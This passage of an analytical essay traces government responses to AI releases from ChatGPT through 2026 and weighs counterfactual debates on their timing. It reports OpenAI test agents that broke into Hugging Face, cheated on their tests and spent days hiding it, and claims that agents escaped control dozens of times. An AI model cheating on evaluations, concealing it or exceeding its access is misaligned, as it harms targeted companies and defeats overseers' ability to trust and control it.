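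Bing also makes it harder to separate the effect of ChatGPT's launch from the effect of GPT-4's greater capability. Microsoft confirmed on 14 March that the Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4. Some of the public had therefore used the model five weeks before its official release, so a reaction in late February could be partly to GPT-4.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act was already under way before ChatGPT's release, so its earlier drafts help show what ChatGPT changed. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants. Makers of chatbots mostly had to ensure that users knew they were talking to a machine. Sorting systems by purpose was poorly suited to a model with many different uses.

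European governments had discussed general-purpose AI since late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's launch, and the Future of Life Institute had lobbied for rules on it. In November 2022 the governments' ambassadors approved a text that extended some of the requirements for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems and left the details for later. Ministers adopted the text on 6 December, six days after the launch, but it was not a response to ChatGPT.

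The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position in February 2023, when the two members leading its work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed that the high-risk list include systems that generate complex text without human oversight. The proposal was not adopted, but they made it before GPT-4's release and the pause letter. Of the four causes, ChatGPT's launch best explains the proposal, though Bing may also have contributed.

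The pause letter then had its own effect on the European Parliament. On 17 April a dozen members, including Benifei and Tudorache, published a reply that accepted the letter's central message but called parts of it alarmist. They promised rules for very powerful AI and asked President Biden and the Commission's president to call a world summit on it, almost two months before Sunak announced his. In June the Parliament voted for separate duties for developers of foundation models.

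France, Germany and Italy tried in November to replace those duties with codes of conduct, and the dispute almost prevented a deal. The December 2023 compromise set two levels of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, secure them and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Its preamble lists help with making weapons and loss of human control among the dangers.

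The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) contrasts its binding rules with the lighter American approach. ChatGPT's launch did not bring the European law forward, and may have delayed it by starting an argument about foundation models. It mainly affected the law's content, adding a chapter that was not in the 2021 draft. In Washington, ChatGPT mainly affected the timing, and it does little to explain the rules on the most capable models. The difference is probably because European legislators already had a nearly finished text, and ChatGPT made a gap in it embarrassing.

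China also drafted rules for generative AI in April 2023, after the launch, and finalized them in July, although OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there. A government could evidently react to a product popular elsewhere if it expected local companies to copy it.

### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. It nearly matched OpenAI's best public model on several tests, reportedly at a much lower cost. A week later DeepSeek's free app topped the download chart in Apple's US App Store, and the chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

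Governments reacted faster to DeepSeek than they had to ChatGPT. President Trump called its release a wake-up call for American industry on the day technology shares fell. Italy's data-protection authority, which had blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, blocked DeepSeek's app on 30 January 2025. By mid-February, Taiwan and Australia had barred it from government devices, South Korea had suspended new downloads, and members of the US House had introduced a bill to keep it off federal devices.

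Almost all of the official response to DeepSeek's R1 concerned personal data, national security and competition with China. Some safety researchers considered it dangerous that anyone could download R1 and remove its safeguards, but extinction risk played no visible part in the official response. The DeepSeek case shows that a popular, capable chatbot can prompt quick government action without a surge of concern about existential risk. The bans also resembled many governments' earlier restrictions on TikTok, so officials had a procedure to copy.

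### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Philenews' *AI Mythos* (2026) reports that the company had found the model better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic said it had found thousands of severe flaws across every major operating system and browser. The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws* reports that about 40 organisations initially had access, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

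Within days, the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about Anthropic's Mythos model. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Fed had no access to the model and would not get it for at least three months. The Fed was therefore acting on a danger it could not test for itself, whereas senators in 2023 had tried ChatGPT and described what it did.

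Other countries followed the same month:

- In Britain, the Bank of England and other regulators consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, and planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges within two weeks, according to Bug's *Uzbuna među europskim i svjetskim regulatorima zbog Anthropica*.
- South Korea's Financial Services Commission held an emergency meeting with the security chiefs of banks and insurers, Bug adds.
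- India's government called a meeting of several ministries and ordered precautions for the financial sector, according to To Vima's *Τι είναι και τι θέλει το Mythos;* (2026).
- Canada's banking regulator named Mythos in an email to banks' technology chiefs, which became public under access-to-information rules (Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, tells the story).
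- The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times but had not obtained access by late April.

Canada's finance minister told reporters that the danger from the AI model Mythos was unknown, whereas the Strait of Hormuz was at least a danger with known dimensions. China had no official access to ChatGPT or Mythos, but Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told To Vima that Mythos was the country's second wake-up call after ChatGPT.

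It was unclear how dangerous Mythos was. Britain's AI Security Institute found clear progress over earlier models, especially in multi-step attacks, but could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Philenews reports that some experts thought the usual publicity around a new model had added to the alarm. Anthropic also stood to benefit commercially if people thought its model was that powerful. Unlike in 2023, however, governments had an official body that could check part of a company's claim.

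The effect in Washington went well beyond banking. Trump had promised to leave the technology industry alone. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes his order of 2 June as a sharp change. Geo News says concerns over Mythos triggered the order. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) also names OpenAI's rival model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a cause. The order told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to use them to decide which models the government should see early. The companies had wanted to give the government 14 days with a model, but it got 30.

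Participation was voluntary, but ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic disabled some access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response to a mandatory government export-control directive, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). Nothing comparable happened to OpenAI's models in 2023.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident of July 2026 began when OpenAI started about 10,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, in a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for developers. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, gave these figures to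 a Senate subcommittee. He said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it.

The damage was modest. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five datasets of customer content, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The models were mainly an unreleased research system with reduced safeguards, which the public could not have used.

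Congress took longer to respond to the Hugging Face breach than financial regulators had taken to respond to Mythos. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry about eight weeks later. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) notes that he cited recent warnings of existential risk. The list of dangers he kept at the May 2023 hearing had not included extinction. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate demands for information from both parties.

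A Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026 addressed AI agents beyond human control, a subject most senators had avoided in July 2023. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". Much of the argument was familiar. Senator Josh Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their products cause, much as he had three years earlier, and Senator Joni Ernst said China would not pause if America did. Senator Richard Blumenthal was unimpressed by the agreement the White House had reached with the companies the day before, saying they could simply stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

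That agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page signed by six companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee. The controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, much like what happened in the July incident. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as an invitation for the companies to press ahead and police themselves. On 3 December officials and the companies set deadlines of the end of the month for auditors and 31 January 2027 for a board review, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

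On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it was investigating the industry. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI information demands of more than 50 pages each. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links the pressure from regulators to the summer's breaches. Infobae says Reuters traced the investigation to a series of incidents reported since July, so the break-in was probably not its only cause.

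California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state claims that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Congress had still passed no general AI law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. As in 2023, the executive branch acted and legislators held hearings.

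### Was wide public use necessary?

Public access to a capable system was probably necessary for such a broad government response in 2023. Governments had done almost nothing about GPT-3, LaMDA or the other GPT-3.5 models, and very little about image generators. ChatGPT, the first system to provoke hearings, a ban and meetings with heads of government, was open to anyone and worked well enough to impress the people who tried it. But none of the earlier systems had GPT-4's abilities, and no famous researcher had resigned over them. The earlier cases therefore can't show how governments would have treated GPT-4 if only developers had been able to use it.

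By 2026, an AI system clearly did not need wide use to draw government attention. Mythos reached a few dozen organisations and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not on sale, yet both drew a stronger official response than image generators with millions of users had. The amount of harm doesn't explain the difference, since fake pornography had real victims in 2022 and Mythos had no known victims in April 2026.

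ChatGPT may itself explain why a credible report about a new model was enough to draw government attention in 2026. By then, officials had used chatbots for years, and several governments had institutes that tested models, founded during or soon after the surge of 2023. On this view, the public had to experience a capable chatbot once before a report alone could have that effect.

Another possible explanation is the kind of danger involved. Bank regulators know they are responsible for responding to a program that can break into banks. Governments reacted quickly to such news before ChatGPT. When researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, in December 2021, America's cybersecurity agency issued an emergency directive within about a week, and the White House called in technology companies the next month. Governments might have reacted to Mythos in much the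 same way had it existed in 2021. ChatGPT suggested many vague dangers that no particular agency was responsible for, so fame may have mattered more in drawing government attention to them.

Nine cases cannot settle this, because most of them differ in several ways at once. The American reactions came under different presidents, for example, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened while governments were still dealing with Mythos. These are also the cases that people remember, so a quiet briefing that changed a policy would be missing. The comparison is more useful for ruling out simple answers, such as that governments respond to ability alone or to harm alone, than for measuring how much each factor contributed.

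Popular chatbots still attract official attention, mostly of a different kind. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm they say ChatGPT does to minors, according to Infobae. In covert tests by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, four popular chatbots eventually produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, planned hearings in the new Congress.

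By the November 2026 midterm elections, voters had other reasons to care about AI. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cited an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which people can oppose without having used a chatbot. The Democrats won both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said it was still unclear what they would do about AI.

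## Whether the attention would have come without ChatGPT

None of the earlier AI systems can show how governments would have reacted to GPT-4 if people had not used ChatGPT first. People were arguing about this before GPT-4 came out. In the most detailed exchange, which began in early 2023, Paul Christiano thought something else would soon have had much the same effect as ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, thought ChatGPT mattered far more. Both had a stake in the answer. Christiano was defending his 2017 to 2020 work on RLHF against the charge that it had sped up AI, which Habryka had been making for two years.

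They were arguing mostly about investment, but Christiano's reasoning applies to governments as well. It has three premises:

1. In late 2022 most people badly underrated what language models could do.
2. ChatGPT had its effect by correcting that mistake.
3. Something else would soon have corrected it, probably GPT-4's release.

If all three are true, ChatGPT changed the date at which governments took notice and not much else.

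Developers had used GPT-3.5 models for months before ChatGPT's release while governments showed no interest, and ChatGPT's command of language surprised even Bengio. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* quotes a remark from the Bletchley summit that regulators "couldn't imagine GPT-3's implications until ChatGPT". The person who made the remark also noticed that almost nobody at the summit discussed agents, perhaps because the agents of 2023 worked too poorly for people to imagine better ones. The Senate held its hearing on agents after the break-in at Hugging Face.

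### RLHF or a free web page

The second premise leaves open which feature of ChatGPT changed people's minds. Habryka thought it was mainly RLHF, which he credited with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He considered it almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He added that a year and a half had passed since GPT-3 and that no laboratory other than Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, had set up RLHF. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which strengthens his argument, but he overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, which also used RLHF.

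Christiano replied that GPT-3.5 was significantly more capable than GPT-3. OpenAI had trained one GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-002, to imitate good examples (supervised training) and the next, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. In the comparisons Christiano had seen, text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. He attributed ChatGPT's success to being designed for the public instead of developers, being easy to access, and people not knowing how far language models had come. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only to imitate good dialogues.

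Other users disagreed about this. One had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found the results unimpressive, but noticed on the day ChatGPT was released that it was much better at dialogue. Another guessed that a journalist or investor would have been about as excited by a chatbot built from imitation and a few clever tricks as by ChatGPT.

Habryka doubted that imitation would have been good enough. He argued that writing suitable examples would have taken much more work and given OpenAI less control over details, such as keeping the chatbot away from controversial remarks. He thought such remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, while Christiano thought it was that the underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. Christiano also bet, correctly, that OpenAI had used written dialogues for ChatGPT too.

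After another writer guessed that Microsoft had trained Bing's chatbot without RLHF, Habryka took the chatbot as an example of the next best method after RLHF. He called the result "economically unviable" and pointed out that people had been trying to provoke ChatGPT for months with much less disastrous results. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained its chatbot badly. It repeated itself a lot, unlike text-davinci-002 and an early version of LaMDA, neither of which had gone through RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the explanation, but he doubted it and suggested a bet. He expected that if Microsoft tried to fix the chatbot with more supervised training alone, it would keep making far worse mistakes than ChatGPT.

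Bing's chatbot is weak evidence for either man's view because its bad behaviour could have had several causes. It was a different product running on a different model, GPT-4, and its training method was unknown. It could also search the web, so users could plant text online for it to find. The most plausible suggestion came from a participant who guessed that RLHF did little to improve good answers but more to prevent bad ones, which would matter because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers.

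However, a chatbot can worry legislators without being profitable. Bing's hostile replies turned Gary Marcus towards policy, and a ChatGPT without RLHF might have alarmed senators sooner if OpenAI had been willing to release it and keep it online. One writer argued the opposite, saying that people could blame Bing's behavior on Microsoft's obvious haste, whereas ChatGPT looked like a serious attempt at safety that still kept failing. The writer had not checked this impression with ordinary users.

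RLHF therefore probably mattered more to ChatGPT's commercial success than to governments' interest in it. Free access and a simple chat window mattered to both.

### Whether GPT-4 would have done the same

Christiano's third premise is the weakest, because it depends on how OpenAI would have released GPT-4. GPT-4 could still have impressed people who had never used a capable chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, quoted in *AI #4*, that the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation, but that comparison only matters to people who had already used GPT-3.5. A senator new to chatbots would have seen GPT-3.5's fluency and GPT-4's added ability for the first time together.

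But that senator would have needed access to GPT-4, and OpenAI might not have had a chatbot to put it in. According to a February 2023 Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI decided in autumn 2022 to shelve its chatbot and concentrate on more specialised products. It changed course in November, after those products failed to catch on inside the company. If they had done a little better, GPT-4 might have reached the public as specialised tools, or reached only developers, and then few politicians would have talked to it.

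Someone other than OpenAI could have released a popular chatbot. Altman later said that OpenAI had offered the underlying model to developers for about ten months and that he had expected one of them to build something like ChatGPT. Nobody did, though for a long time OpenAI's rules had prohibited most of the interesting uses of chatbots. Microsoft also had GPT-4 and a search engine to put it in, although it might have moved more slowly if ChatGPT had not become famous first. With so many companies close to a good chatbot, one of them would likely have released one in 2023, but it is much less certain that this would have happened by March.

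Christiano said that, in general, he tended to think fundamentals mattered more, while Habryka tended to see events as contingent and random. Habryka's view fits the timing of the attention, since ChatGPT was nearly cancelled, but Christiano's fits the eventual result, since the attention could have come by a number of other routes.

A second exchange, in late 2023, began with Ngo's claim that the wave of interest in regulation had not been feasible before ChatGPT. Another writer agreed with most of what Ngo had written but thought OpenAI should have held ChatGPT back until it could release it alongside GPT-4. The writer thought this would have delayed Google DeepMind's acceleration by a few months without reducing public awareness. Someone replied that it would have delayed public awareness by just as long, since the first version of ChatGPT had created that awareness. The writer who had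 favored waiting conceded the delay but guessed, without much confidence, that the greater shock of GPT-4 would have made up for it. The answer was that OpenAI would have limited use of GPT-4, so most people would still have formed their opinion from GPT-3.5.

The objection about the delay is correct, but the one about limits is less convincing because the proposal was to release both models together. Most people would have used the free model while journalists and experts described the other. This is roughly what happened from 14 March 2023, except that the public had by then known ChatGPT for three and a half months.

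### At most 104 days

Suppose that GPT-4 would have had the same effect as ChatGPT, with the same lag. ChatGPT's launch then brought governments' attention forward by at most the 104 days between the two releases, or just under 15 weeks. If Bing's chatbot had come out on the same date and had been enough, the figure would be 69 days. Moving the main events of 2023 by the full 104 days gives these dates:

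| Event | Actual date | 104 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's Senate hearing | 16 May 2023 | 28 August 2023 |
| Sunak's joint statement with company heads | 24 May 2023 | 5 September 2023 |
| Biden's executive order | 30 October 2023 | 11 February 2024 |
| First day of the Bletchley summit | 1 November 2023 | 13 February 2024 |

A delay of this size would have changed little in Washington or London. The Senate is usually in recess in late August, so the hearing would have moved to September. Biden would have had eleven months left in office after signing the order, and even the tasks with 270-day deadlines would have come due before Trump rescinded it. Sunak would still have held his summit before he lost power in July 2024.

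The European Union is the most likely exception, because its law was already nearly finished. The European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models in June 2023, more than six months after ChatGPT's launch but only three months after GPT-4's release. If its members had had only those three months, they might have settled for something vaguer.

The true delay could have been shorter than 104 days. Much of what governments did followed the spring's warnings, and Hinton might have given his at about the same time without ChatGPT, since his reasons came largely from PaLM and his own research. His audience would have been less prepared, but that would not necessarily have delayed him.

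The delay could also have been much longer, because the limit of 104 days holds only if the public could have easily tried GPT-4 when it was released. If OpenAI had offered it only to developers, government attention might not have come until the next popular chatbot, and the dates of 2023 can't be used to limit how long that would have taken. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI would have released GPT-4 on the same day. ChatGPT's success may have changed its plans, but probably not by much, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT.

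A participant in a related debate described two ways a response can depend on a release. In the first, the response is a reaction to hype and takes time, so delaying the hype by a month delays the response by a month. In the second, the response depends on how capable the visible systems are, so an earlier, weaker release makes little difference once a better one is out. The participant thought that investment fell somewhere between the two and that regulation was closer to the first, which is plausible for 2023. By 2026, when financial regulators held meetings within days of the Mythos announcement, capability seemed to matter more.

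### The time that ChatGPT may have cost

ChatGPT also encouraged companies to develop AI faster, a possible harm to weigh against any benefit from earlier attention. Christiano and Habryka tried to estimate the size of this effect. Habryka first guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment, largely because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano found this unreasonable and asked how much money was going into AI altogether.

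Habryka estimated total investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. He guessed that investment varied by about half that amount from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on how well particular products did. That made $50–125 billion attributable to products, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 per cent of it. He thought that share was reasonable for the most successful AI product so far. When he saw the UBS estimate of 100 million users, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

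Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. He was probably happy to accept the $10 billion figure as a 2 to 5 per cent increase in the total. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that the launch as a whole had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money would go towards AGI more directly than most AI spending, making it three to five times as harmful. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

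These numbers are guesses, as both men said. Another participant thought the total was inflated. If each new employee required $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment, $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 of them, and four technology companies would each have had to spend that much in a year. If the total was smaller, either ChatGPT's $10 billion was a larger share of investment or the $10 billion was also too high.

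If ChatGPT drew governments' attention to AI risk 15 weeks early and brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, a simple subtraction suggests that they gained 11 to 14 weeks to prepare. With Habryka's estimate, the result ranges from a gain of seven weeks to a loss of one week.

But the two figures are different kinds of estimate. The 15 weeks are an upper limit that assumes GPT-4 would have taken ChatGPT's place. The estimates for AGI are averages over all possible outcomes, including those in which GPT-4 would have set off the same race a few months later. The weeks gained and lost also differ in value. Those gained in 2023 were spent on hearings and consultations, while those lost would come from the period just before AGI, when researchers could study the systems that matter most. Early attention could still be worth more than this comparison suggests if it leads to something lasting,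 such as the institutes in Britain and America that were still testing models in 2026.

The race may also have made governments' attention less useful. Habryka feared that regulation would be much harder once both Microsoft and Google were committed to AI. Someone replied that large companies often welcome rules that they can afford but smaller competitors cannot. It is hard to express either possibility as a number of weeks.

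### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI has claimed that giving governments time was part of its strategy. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published in February 2023, Altman wrote that a gradual transition "gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening", try the systems for themselves, and put regulation in place while the stakes are still fairly low.

Altman's statement accurately describes what senators did that spring, but this is a reason for suspicion, because he published it almost three months after the launch, when ChatGPT was already famous. In the late 2023 exchange, somebody asked whether anyone at OpenAI had given public awareness as a reason for the timing of ChatGPT's release, since it sounded like a justification invented afterwards, and was answered with a quotation from Altman's statement. OpenAI was therefore using the argument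 early in 2023, but it may not have had it in mind when it released ChatGPT.

There is better evidence that OpenAI believed in gradual release in general. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* uses 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021 to study how AI researchers changed the way they shared work that they feared might harm society. Its cases include GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages, with the more capable versions later, and GPT-3, which OpenAI let developers use under controlled access. The practice was therefore at least three years old when ChatGPT came out. But its purpose had been caution about a risky model, which does not require releasing a chatbot to millions of people.

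OpenAI does not seem to have expected much from ChatGPT in particular. On launch day Altman called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release", in a thread that Willison reproduces. Greg Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". OpenAI had nearly shelved ChatGPT for lack of enthusiasm, so it was probably not relying on it to draw Congress's attention. Internal documents from before 30 November 2022 could show otherwise, but none has become public in these debates.

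Ngo also changed his view of the strategy afterwards, writing that the AI safety community, himself included, had been too pessimistic about gradual release. He worked at OpenAI, on its governance team according to the podcast Manifold, and declared this as a conflict of interest. If the results surprised even him, OpenAI probably believed in gradual release in general, without its staff expecting it to help public awareness as much as it did.

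Critics distrusted the statement for another reason. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI to an oil company that consults environmentalists, makes thoughtful promises about climate change and then carries on as before until the threat becomes "real". *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* includes a passage where Altman says the downsides of releasing models might come to outweigh the benefits, and that OpenAI would then change its plans significantly. He listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides. Habryka shared this worry but thought ChatGPT had already started the race.

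### Dividing the credit

A year after ChatGPT's release, habryka and OliviaJ discussed in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* whether warnings about AI risk could have worked without it. Habryka offered two competing explanations for the change in 2023. In the first, people who worried about extinction had kept quiet for years on the advice of policy specialists, then lost patience with that advice after FTX collapsed and wrote the open letters. The letters changed policy, and might have done so at least a year earlier. As evidence, he mentioned that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had taken an interest in the subject in 2015. In the second, the change depended entirely on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and anyone who raised the subject before then would have been "laughed out of the room".

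OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington to work on policy, was not convinced that anyone could have spoken so openly before ChatGPT without the backlash people feared. A reader of the discussion thought that people spoke up because everyone could see ChatGPT, so they expected to be taken seriously, and that FTX had almost nothing to do with it. Being taken seriously seems to have taken more than ChatGPT, since in early 2023 the White House press secretary was still laughing at a question about extinction after GPT-4 had come out.

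If government attention required both the warnings and ChatGPT, it can't be divided into a separate share for each. Christiano ran into a version of this problem when he objected that Habryka's way of giving credit would explain far more than all of the variation in AI investment, once GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's money and other causes were also credited. He later corrected himself, because the squares of independent effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only $100 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². ChatGPT could therefore have had a $10 billion effect even if many other causes had effects as large.

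This works for causes that act independently, which the causes of the 2023 surge did not. In the simplest case, with two causes, the loss from removing each one depends on how they combine:

| How the causes combine | Loss without the first | Loss without the second | Sum of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Both are necessary | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| Either is sufficient | 0% | 0% | 0% |

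For talk of extinction, ChatGPT and the warnings were close to the second row. If Christiano was right, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were closer to the third row as ways of making people notice AI. The advocacy belongs with the warnings. When Matthew Barnett argued that governments had responded mainly to progress in AI, a reader objected that the policies had not "just happened" and had taken a huge amount of work. Both can be right, since the policy work may have depended on progress in AI.

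Game theorists divide credit in such cases using the Shapley value. A cause's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when the causes are introduced one at a time, in every possible order. With two causes, each gets half the credit in all three rows of the table. The rule is fair, but it gives the same split whether nothing could have replaced ChatGPT's launch or GPT-4 would have made it unnecessary 104 days later.
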